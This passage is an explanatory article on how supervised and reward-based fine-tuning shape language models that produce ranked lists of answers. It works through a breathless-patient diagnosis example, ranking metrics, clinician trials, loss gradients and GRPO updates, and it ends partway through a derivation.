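# Supervised and Reward-Based Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Ranked Answers

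## How language models are fine-tuned and how ranked answers are scored

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. It gets most of its abilities from a long first round of training on general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round that adapts the model to a particular job. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). In SFT, developers give the model finished answers to copy. In RFT, they let the model write its own answers, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. The choice of method matters most when the model should list candidates in order of likelihood but the training data mark only one as correct, as in medical diagnosis.

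Consider a 70-year-old man who arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with a cough, a slight fever and swollen ankles. He could have heart failure, pneumonia or a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways). A blood clot in the lung and asthma are less likely but still worth considering. Doctors do confuse these conditions. According to *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis*, between a third and almost half of elderly patients admitted with heart failure, a COPD flare-up or pneumonia get improper treatment for it in the emergency department. Suppose the man's hospital file, and so the dataset later built from such files, lists pneumonia as his only diagnosis.

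That entry is the *ground-truth label*, the one answer that a dataset records as correct. A *reference answer* is the full text that SFT trains the model to reproduce. It might be the single word "pneumonia", or three paragraphs of reasoning that end in that word, or a list of five diagnoses. A *ranked list* is several candidate answers in one response, ordered from most to least likely. For this patient a model might write:

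1. Heart failure
2. COPD flare-up
3. Pneumonia
4. Blood clot in the lung
5. Asthma

### The two kinds of training

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt *x* (here, the description of the patient), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the model produces a stop token. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole response *y*:

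π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over all the token sequences that could follow a prompt. Researchers call a model viewed this way a *policy*. Any one sequence has a tiny probability, because there are so many ways to word a diagnosis, but one can add up the probabilities of all the responses that put heart failure first. Supervised and reward-based fine-tuning both move probability from some responses to others, but they differ in how they pick the responses that gain probability.

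Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on reference answers from a dataset. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective as minimizing the average of −log π(y | x) over pairs of prompts x and reference answers y. That quantity is zero when the model is certain to produce the reference answer, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Training therefore raises the probability of each reference token, given the tokens before it. If the reference answer is "pneumonia", training shifts probability to that word from the alternatives, including "heart failure". Jiang and colleagues note that SFT has the usual weaknesses of imitation. The result depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and small errors can compound once the model has strayed from what the demonstrations covered.

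RFT maximizes the expected reward r(x, y), where *y* is now a response sampled from the policy, the model being trained. For the breathless patient, the training program might sample eight responses, give 1 to each list that contains pneumonia and 0 to the others, and then adjust the model, usually by a policy-gradient method, to make the lists that scored 1 more likely. Nobody has to write an example answer, but if none of the eight samples mentions pneumonia, all of them score 0 and there is no basis in the scores for preferring one to another. The reward can come from a fixed rule such as the pneumonia check (a *verifiable reward*), a *reward model* that developers have trained on people's preferences, or a *judge*, a second language model prompted to grade the response.

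A label is enough to compute a reward, but teaching a model to produce top-K lists by SFT requires someone to construct reference lists first. *SkinFlow* (2026), which presents a skin-disease model, gives this as one of two reasons for choosing reinforcement learning. The other is that one disease often has several names, which SFT's token-by-token matching handles poorly. Constructing the lists is possible but takes extra work. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of ranked answers to medical questions, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues had a larger model write the lists and kept only the correct responses. This works, although the items around the label, and their order, then come from the larger model rather than the dataset.

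### Three things called ranking

In this literature, "ranking" refers to three different tasks, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

In the example above, the model writes a ranked list, generating the candidates as well as ordering them, so it can leave out the right diagnosis or include a disease that does not exist. A *reranker* has the easier task of ordering candidates it is given, such as a hundred web pages or a fixed catalogue of forty causes of breathlessness. In *preference ranking*, people rank whole responses. An annotator reads two or more complete answers about the patient and marks which is better, and developers train a reward model on many such judgements. The answers need not contain lists, but a reward model trained this way can also score a response that is itself a ranked list of diagnoses.

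### Scoring a list against one label

The usual measures come from research on search engines. They all use the position of the correct item, which is third in the list above.

*Top-k accuracy* is the share of questions whose label appears among the first *k* items. For a single question it is 1 or 0. The list above scores 0 on top-1 and top-2 accuracy and 1 on top-3 and top-5. The score can vary a lot with *k*. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a diagnostic model from Google, on 302 difficult published cases. The final diagnosis was first in 29% of its lists and among the first ten in 59%.

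*Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first correct item, or 0 if no item is correct. If the first correct item is third, the reciprocal rank is 1/3, or about 0.33. The average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

*Discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) gives every item a relevance score, divides it by a logarithm that grows with the item's position *i*, and adds up the results:

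DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

The divisors for the first five positions are 1, 1.58, 2, 2.32 and 2.58. If pneumonia has relevance 1 and everything else 0, the DCG of the list is 1/2 = 0.5. *Normalised* DCG (NDCG) divides this by the highest DCG any ordering could reach. The best ordering puts pneumonia first and scores 1, so NDCG is also 0.5.

| Position of the label | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
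|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Not in the list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a single label, NDCG works like reciprocal rank but penalizes lower ranks less. It becomes more useful when somebody has graded the alternatives. Suppose a panel of doctors reviews the case and gives pneumonia 2 points, heart failure, COPD and the blood clot 1 point each, and asthma none. The same list now has a DCG of 1 + 0.63 + 1 + 0.43 = 3.06. The best possible order would have a DCG of 3.56, so NDCG is 0.86. The score rose from 0.50 for the same model output because the annotators recorded more of their judgments.

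Averages can also hide large differences between models. A model that puts the label first for half of all patients and leaves it out for the rest has an MRR of 0.5, and so does a model that always puts it second. The first model has higher top-1 accuracy (50% versus 0%), but the second has higher top-5 accuracy (100% versus 50%). Which model is better for a hospital depends on how the list is used.

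Scores also depend on what counts as a match. For example, exact match treats "community-acquired pneumonia" and "pneumonia" as different answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues scored lists both by exact match and with a language-model judge that accepts equivalent wording. Averaged over their four benchmarks, lists from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contained the label 18% of the time by exact match and 68% of the time according to the judge. "List accuracy" figures from two different papers may therefore not be comparable.

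### Whether a list serves the user better

The argument for lists begins with what people do when software gives them one answer and it is wrong. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to a single suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings among inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. (The experimenters had made the first ten suggestions correct on purpose, to build up trust.)

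A larger trial used almost the same case as the breathless patient in the running example. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were as causes. Without software, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anybody aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Heatmaps that exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray did not significantly help.

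Taveekitworachai and colleagues cite this trial to support ranked lists. They argue that a single answer invites over-reliance, while a list reflects the real uncertainty and resembles the *differential diagnosis*, the set of candidate conditions that doctors already draw up. The trial shows that wrong advice from software sways clinicians, but not whether a ranked list would have done less harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, participants saw the model's rating for the conditions in question, and no group saw a ranked list.

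Experiments that gave lists to doctors have had mixed results. In the most favourable, by McDuff and colleagues, clinicians wrote their own differential diagnoses, first unaided and then with help. The lists of clinicians who used AMIE contained the final diagnosis in 51.7% of cases, against 44.4% for those who used search engines and reference works. Nearly all of the gain was in the lower positions, as the right diagnosis came first in 25.2% of lists after help from AMIE and in 24.3% after searching. Clinicians could also question AMIE, so they had more help than a list alone would provide.

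Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, tested something closer to the bare list. They gave 11 of 22 physicians a ten-item list with each of 16 cases, and by design half of the lists lacked the correct diagnosis. Accuracy was 57.4% with lists and 56.3% without. Physicians with lists were more accurate than those without when the list included the correct diagnosis (84.1% against 72.7%) and less accurate when it did not (30.7% against 38.6%). Neither difference was statistically significant in this small trial, but the pattern is what one would expect if people mostly choose from the options they are shown.

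Giving people a ranked list of answers does not always help them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses in order, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The list contained the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis, but radiologists given the list did no better, within the margin of error, than those working alone. The group given step-by-step reasoning gained 12.2 percentage points. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of assessments, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct, compared with 25% to 31% for a wrong single diagnosis.

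The argument for lists implies the opposite result. The comparison is rough, because in 20 cases the first item was wrong in only seven and the single answer in five, and these may not have been the same patients. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. That would explain why doctors stay within the list, but it does not obviously explain why they settle on the top item. Perhaps they treat the order itself as a recommendation.

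A fixed-length (top-k) list also doesn't show whether a case is easy or hard. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a randomised trial on three classification tasks, in which some participants saw a fixed number of likely options and others saw sets whose size varied to show the model's uncertainty. People were more accurate with the variable sets in all three tasks.

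The main thing missing from a ranked list is how much more likely each item is than the next. Suppose the model gives the five diagnoses, from heart failure down to asthma, probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% for one patient, and 24%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 16% for another. The ranked lists are identical and get the same score on every measure in the table above, but a doctor might start treating the first patient for heart failure and would want more tests for the second. Taveekitworachai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their format. There is some evidence that physicians can use the missing information. In a June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which contained deliberate errors. Those who also saw an accuracy rating for each case reasoned significantly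 better. The ratings were averages from three language models and applied to the case as a whole. A model needs separate training to attach a confidence to each item in a list.

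## What supervised fine-tuning on a single reference answer teaches

When SFT raises the probability of a label, the loss function determines how much each alternative loses. Before choosing a token, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

SFT minimizes the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single reference token y is

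L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The derivative with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target:

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − tⱼ

Here tⱼ is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token, which is called a *one-hot* target. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so the reference token's logit rises in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other logit falls in proportion to its token's probability. For a longer reference answer, the loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

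Suppose the label for the breathless patient is pneumonia, and each diagnosis is a single token, as is "everything else". The model starts with the probabilities in the second column.

| Diagnosis | Before | Target | Gradient | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (the label) | 0.40 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.610 |
| Heart failure | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.206 |
| COPD flare-up | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.108 |
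| Everything else | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.076 |

The last column shows the probabilities after subtracting the gradient from the logits once. (Real steps are far smaller and change the model's weights rather than the logits.) The symptoms fit heart failure and COPD as well as before, but both diagnoses now have a lower probability under the model. Heart failure, the most plausible alternative, lost the largest share of its probability, 41%, while everything else lost only 24%.

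### Why single labels need not produce certainty

Training takes steps on many patients. Suppose a hundred patients in the dataset have practically the same description, and the hospital recorded pneumonia for 40 of them, heart failure for 35, a COPD flare-up for 15 and something else for 10. The average gradient over these patients is pⱼ − qⱼ, where pⱼ is the model's probability for diagnosis j and qⱼ is the share of patients with label j. The gradient is zero when the model's probabilities equal these shares. The starting probabilities in the table equal them, so the steps towards pneumonia and the steps towards the other diagnoses cancel.

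The average loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the frequency of the labels. A model that was certain of pneumonia would pay an enormous loss on the other 60 patients. So single labels do not in themselves force certainty, and a model at this optimum would have what it needs for a ranked list, since one could sort the diagnoses by probability. (The order would reflect what hospitals write down, which may differ from what patients have.)

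Real datasets seldom contain a hundred near-identical patients. Most prompts occur once, with one label, and developers often train on the same data for several passes, or *epochs*. A large model can tell patients apart by incidental details, such as an exact age or an odd phrase in the notes. For each prompt, one answer has a label frequency of 100%, so the loss keeps falling until the model gives that answer a probability of 1.

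Mathematicians have proved that if a straight line can separate two classes of training examples, gradient descent on a linear classifier increases the weights without limit and drives the predicted probabilities to 0 or 1. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites this result and suggests that something similar probably happens in large language models, though the proof does not cover them.

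*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) cites an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on problems that can be solved by several ways of reasoning. Models trained on only one way per problem became less likely to find a correct answer in repeated attempts, even when the dataset as a whole was balanced between the ways. The label-frequency argument relies on balance across the dataset, which did not prevent the decline in this experiment.

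### Coverage falls as training goes on

Researchers measure this loss with *pass@k*, also called *coverage*, which is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability ρ, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ. They report the average over all questions.

The clearest measurements come from Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems, using only each problem's final answer as the reference, and tested it on 500 others.

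| Epochs of SFT | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The model's pass@1, the usual measure, improved with every epoch. But the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell from about two thirds to less than half. The same happened with a model almost nine times larger.

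This can happen only over several questions, because on a single question a higher ρ raises pass@k for every k. Chen and colleagues give an example with two questions and two models. One model is certain of its answers but is right only on the first question, so it scores 50% however many times it is sampled. The other gives each correct answer a probability of 0.1, so it scores 10% on one attempt, overtakes the first model at the seventh, and approaches 100% with more attempts. They found that their fine-tuned model had become more like the first. Its confidence in its most likely answer rose from epoch to epoch, but only a small part of its highly confident answers were correct. Easy problems made this worse, and training on the easiest ones already reduced coverage on the test set late in the first epoch.

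Dang and colleagues saw the same pattern in two smaller models on school mathematics. Pass@1 kept rising over ten epochs, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early. They drew a hundred solutions per problem and found that the model had converged on one line of reasoning as well as one answer.

A model that improves must lose some diversity, because the probability it adds to the correct answer comes from other answers. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a study of language models playing games, tracked accuracy and diversity together during training to try to separate this unavoidable loss from any further loss. In most cases, diversity collapsed within the first few epochs, much faster than accuracy improved and by more than the higher accuracy required.

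But the fall in coverage depends a lot on the reference answers. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on full worked solutions, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, and was still 60.9% after five. The model's confidence in its most likely answer also grew much less. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a broad mix of math, science and coding questions, and pass@k did not fall, although its growth slowed and the solutions became more alike.

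*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that further SFT can restore some of the diversity that earlier SFT removed. A model fine-tuned on text from two teacher models had lost 62% of its base model's diversity, and further SFT on data from many sources reduced that loss to 38%. This fits the argument by Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, that many failures blamed on the SFT objective come from narrow training data. They tested new instructions and harder tasks in a box-pushing puzzle and a card game, not ranked lists.

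Coverage in mathematics also doesn't translate directly into the quality of a list of diagnoses. Pass@k counts correct answers, and *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) shows that it can miss changes in diversity. Two training methods moved three measures of diversity in opposite directions, but pass@8 and pass@32 on a set of school mathematics problems showed no effect beyond noise. A ranked list is also a single response, so a model could be almost certain of its wording and still name five diseases. The measurements matter most when a model has learned to give one diagnosis per patient and somebody then wants to use it to make lists.

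### Synonyms and positions

When the reference answer is a whole list, training raises the probability of more than one diagnosis. But training still computes the loss token by token, which causes problems with how diagnoses are named and ordered.

Shingles is also called herpes zoster. If the reference answer is "shingles", an SFT step lowers the probability of starting with "herpes", just as it does for "eczema", a different disease. *SkinFlow* gives this as the first of its two objections to SFT. Its reward comes from a judge that can accept either name for shingles.

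If some records say "shingles" and others "herpes zoster", the model can learn both names in proportion to their use. The problem arises when one ranks answers by their wording. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to "shingles", 0.20 to "herpes zoster" and 0.30 to "eczema". Eczema ranks first, although shingles has a total probability of 0.45 under its two names. Merging synonyms before ranking would fix this, but it adds a step that can introduce errors.

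The loss sums −log p over all the tokens of the reference list with equal weight, regardless of rank. An improbable token in the first diagnosis adds no more to the loss than an equally improbable one in the tenth. A disease with a long name contributes more terms than one with a short name, wherever they appear in the list. In *FIRST*, Gangi Reddy, Doo and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of rerankers for search engines, pointing out that misplacing the only relevant passage gets the same penalty as swapping two irrelevant ones.

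The remedy is still supervised. It keeps the usual loss and adds a second one, which compares candidates in pairs and penalizes the model when the passage that should rank lower has the higher logit. Each pair has a weight of 1/(i + j), where i and j are the ranks of its two passages, so a mistake between the first two places has a weight of 1/3 and one between the ninth and tenth has a weight of 1/19.

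Across eleven search collections, average NDCG over the first ten results rose from 52.3% to 54.3%. Without the weights it was 53.8%, so most of the gain came from comparing pairs rather than from favouring the top of the list, though an unknown part came from the new model ranking by the logits of the first token instead of generating the whole order. *RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers such ranking losses alongside the ordinary one in a public software package. The equal treatment of positions is thus a property of plain cross-entropy, and developers who know the full order can train with a different supervised loss.

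### Where the reference lists come from

SFT on ranked lists requires someone to put the answers in order. *SkinFlow*'s second objection, that SFT "requires explicit construction of all possible top-K labels", overstates the requirement, since SFT can work with one acceptable list per image. But most datasets don't contain even one list per image. *SkinFlow* doesn't measure how much either objection matters, because it never compares its model with the same model after SFT on lists. It compares it only with other companies' models and with versions that lack one or two components.

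Doctors could write the lists, but paying them to do so for many thousands of training questions would be expensive. *Rank-GRPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2025) considers human-written lists impractical for film recommendation, because annotators would have to recall a large and changing catalogue and would bring their own tastes to the ranking. In practice, developers get the lists from a larger model, the *teacher*, and then filter or correct them.

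Taveekitworachai and colleagues filtered their medical lists by *rejection sampling*. A 30-billion-parameter teacher model reasoned about each question and wrote a ranked list, which GPT-4o-mini checked against the label. If the list failed, the teacher tried again, up to 20 times, and the researchers discarded questions for which no list passed. The responses that passed, including their reasoning, became the reference answers for a smaller model.

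The checking model was instructed to check only whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the list, so a list could pass even if it ranked that answer last or if the other four diagnoses were absurd. Retries also meant that the smaller model could learn from lists that were untypical of the teacher. If the teacher includes the correct answer in only one list out of ten, it still has an 88% chance of producing an acceptable list within 20 attempts. Discarding the questions for which no list passed removes cases that the teacher found hardest, which may be the ones where a list of alternatives would be most useful.

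Zhu and colleagues instead correct the teacher's lists, with a procedure they call Remap-Reflect-Adjust. Their system recommends films in conversation. A teacher such as GPT-4o first writes a list for each conversation in the training data, which may contain films the service does not offer. Three steps then compute a score for every film in the catalogue:

1. *Remap.* The film at rank k in the teacher's list receives 1/√k points: 1 for the first, 0.71 for the second, 0.58 for the third. A film in the catalogue keeps its points, and similar films in the catalogue also receive some. If the teacher's second choice is unavailable, its 0.71 therefore goes only to similar films, in proportion to their similarity. Films whose descriptions match the conversation get a further bonus.
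2. *Reflect.* The teacher rates the highest-scoring candidates, more of them than the final list will hold, on a scale from −L (worst) to +L (best). The program normalizes the ratings, multiplies them by a fixed weight and adds them to the scores.
3. *Adjust.* Each film's score is multiplied by one number and shifted by another. The program learns both from the films that users in the training data liked, to correct the teacher's tendency to recommend some films too often or too rarely.

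The top N films form the reference list for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues then use the fine-tuned model as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

This pipeline checks much more than whether one label is present, since it guarantees that every item exists and re-evaluates the order. But most of the ranking comes from the teacher, GPT-4o, which supplies first the list and then the ratings, and from choices such as 1/√k, which Zhu and colleagues call heuristic. Data on what users liked is used mainly in the last step, as a correction for each film's overall popularity, so a model that reproduces these lists perfectly has learned GPT-4o's ranking with corrections.

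### Supervised ways to keep several answers

The simplest way to stop SFT from concentrating on one answer is to supply several reference answers for the same prompt. If the breathless patient appears three times in the training data, once each with pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, the loss is lowest when the model gives each diagnosis a probability of one third, so memorizing the prompt no longer makes the model certain of one diagnosis.

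Fithian and colleagues show that fine-tuning on several solutions to each programming problem can raise pass@100, provided that the solutions really differ. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write five solutions to each problem, each time showing it the earlier ones and asking for something different. Then they fine-tuned the same model on all five as if each were an independent answer, without checking whether they were correct. On three benchmarks, pass@100 rose by 10.8, 12.5 and 12.4 percentage points. When the model wrote its five solutions independently, the changes were only +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points, as expected, since independent samples reproduce the distribution the model already has.

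Pass@1 fell by about two points on two of the benchmarks and from 35.7% to 29.3% on the third, but the new model was already ahead with two or three attempts. It could therefore be the better choice for a list of five candidates, though not for a single answer.

Using several teachers also adds variety. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), twelve solutions per problem from twelve teachers gave better coverage after a later round of reinforcement learning than twelve from one teacher. Choosing solutions that solved the problem in different ways also helped when they all came from the same teacher.

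A *soft label* has the same effect, but it gives each answer a target probability instead of repeating examples. The targets for the patient might be 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 instead of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the gradient becomes the difference between the model's probabilities and these targets. At the starting probabilities in the first table, the gradient would be zero, so the training step would not change the probabilities of the alternatives. The targets need a source, such as a panel of doctors or a teacher model's probabilities.

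*Label smoothing* avoids that work by taking a little probability from the label and spreading it evenly over all other tokens. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a study of code generation, label smoothing failed to repair models that had lost their variety through too much SFT. This is weak evidence against soft labels in general, because label smoothing gives heart failure no more probability than a broken ankle and so contains no information about which alternatives are plausible.

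Developers can also keep the single label and change the loss. Chen and colleagues minimize −log(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ), where p is the model's probability of the reference answer and 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that this answer appears at least once in N samples. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a factor that shrinks as p grows. With N = 5, the factor is 0.90 when p is 0.05, but only 0.28 when p is 0.40. In the example, the model would still learn pneumonia, but the gradient that lowers the probability of heart failure would shrink much sooner. After five epochs of training on worked mathematics solutions, this loss with N = 64 gave a higher pass@64 than cross-entropy (64.3% versus 60.9%) but a lower pass@1 (7.8% versus 9.9%).

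Dang and colleagues found a remedy without that drawback by averaging the weights of an early and a late version of the same model. The averaged model generally had higher pass@1 than the late version and higher pass@k than the early one.

A model trained only on single answers can still produce a ranking if SFT has left enough probability on the alternatives. One can sample it a hundred times and sort the diagnoses by frequency. Recommender systems usually use *beam search*, which takes less compute. It builds several answers in parallel, one token at a time, and after each token keeps only the B most probable partial answers.

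That shortcut can discard the best answer. *BEAR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with B = 2. The possible first words are "A" with a probability of 45%, "The" with 30% and "Bocchi" with 25%, so the search drops "Bocchi". But the most probable title is "Bocchi the Rock!" at 23%, because the probabilities of "A" and "The" are split among many titles. On a dataset of books, beam search with B = 10 lost 88% of the correct items that the SFT model placed among its ten most probable.

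Yang and colleagues found that in over 70% of such cases, some token of the correct title was not among the B most likely next tokens. Their training method adds a penalty for this to the SFT loss. It takes only slightly longer than ordinary SFT, whereas simulating the whole search during training takes more than four times as long. Across four product datasets, the method improved recommendations by an average of 12.5% over existing fine-tuning methods. It used one correct item per training example and no reference lists.

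## How policy-gradient training learns from scores, and how it divides credit within a list

The scores used in reinforcement fine-tuning are awkward to learn from because they apply to lists the model has already written. If a list puts pneumonia third, a small change to the model's weights won't alter that. But the weights determine how likely the model is to write such a list again, and policy-gradient methods adjust them to change that probability.

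### From a score to a gradient

For a prompt x, the expected reward adds up the rewards of all possible responses y, each multiplied by its probability:

J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

Only π depends on the weights, so the gradient of J is Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x). Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible responses, and in this form it is not an average that one could estimate from samples. A rule of calculus turns it into one. The derivative of log π is ∇π / π, so ∇π equals π ∇log π, and

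∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

where E is the average over responses sampled from the model. The training program can therefore sample a few responses, score them, multiply the gradient of each one's log-probability by its score, and average the results. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

SFT uses the same gradient, ∇log π, computed on a reference answer. A REINFORCE step is therefore an SFT step on text the model has just written, weighted by the text's score.

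The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Reciprocal rank is never negative, so REINFORCE raises the probability of every sampled list that contains the label. A list with the label in fourth place scores 0.25 and gets a push upwards even if the model usually does much better. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* b, such as the average reward for the prompt. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1:

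E[ b ∇log π(y | x) ] = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The difference r − b is the *advantage*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

### Clipping, group averages and the KL penalty

Generating text is slow, so developers often take several training steps on one batch of samples. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, π_old. To correct for this, the objective multiplies each advantage A by the ratio w = π / π_old, which compares a token's probability now with its probability when the model wrote it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits what the model can gain by changing this ratio. It maximizes

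min( w A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip replaces w by the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10. If A is positive, the objective stops growing once the probability reaches 0.12, and the gradient vanishes. If A is negative, this happens at 0.08. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient alive when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, so later steps can still correct the mistake.

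PPO usually gets its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. It samples G responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

This saves the memory a critic would use. But GRPO calculates a response's advantage only relative to other responses to the same prompt, so developers often run it with far more samples per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

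Most versions also subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the SFT model that training started from. The divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model. The coefficient β is often tiny, such as 0.001.

*Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of product recommendation, gives the exact optimum of this objective when the model names one answer and earns 1 if it matches the label. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref × exp(q/β), where π_ref is its probability under the reference model and q is the chance that it is the label. For example, a reference model that has learned the label shares of the hundred near-identical patients from the discussion of SFT gives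 pneumonia 40%, heart failure 35%, COPD 15% and everything else 10%. With β = 0.1, the optimum changes these to 64%, 34%, 2% and less than 1%. With β = 0.001, pneumonia gets nearly all the probability.

SFT would have left the shares as they were. A reward for single answers favours settling on one diagnosis, because always answering pneumonia earns 0.40 on average, while answering in proportion to the shares earns 0.315. The diagnoses still stay in the same order. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the policy's K most probable answers are at least as likely to include the label as the reference model's.

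### One GRPO update, worked through

Suppose the model writes four lists for the breathless patient, whose label is pneumonia, and the reward is the reciprocal rank. The four rewards have a mean of 0.4375 and a standard deviation of 0.370.

| Position of pneumonia | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 1.52 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.17 | 25% |
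| 4 | 0.25 | −0.1875 | −0.51 | 21% |
| Not in the list | 0 | −0.4375 | −1.18 | 18% |

The last column is calculated as if these were the only lists the model could write, each started at 25%, and training took one step of size 1 on their logits. That step raises the expected reward from 0.44 to 0.53.

The list with pneumonia in second place received half the reward of the best list but only a ninth of its advantage. Training makes the list with pneumonia in fourth place less likely, even though it contains the label, because its reward is below the average. If the other three lists had all missed the label, the rewards would have been 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, and training would have made this list more likely. Its advantage would have been 1.73, higher than that of the perfect list in the table.

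When only one list in a group contains the label, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. In a group of four, that list's advantage is 1.73 whether the label is first or last. The label's position affects training only if at least two lists in the group contain it at different positions.

One could instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, compared the two methods while training models to recommend films, books and music. Recall, the share of the labelled items that appear in the list, differed by about half a percentage point or less in nine of ten comparisons, so the choice seems to matter less in practice than the example suggests.

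### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show that one can write the SFT gradient as a policy gradient with an unusual reward. Let y* be the reference answer, and let 1[y = y*] be 1 if a response equals it and 0 otherwise. Then

∇log π(y* | x) = Σ π(y | x) × (1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) × ∇log π(y | x)

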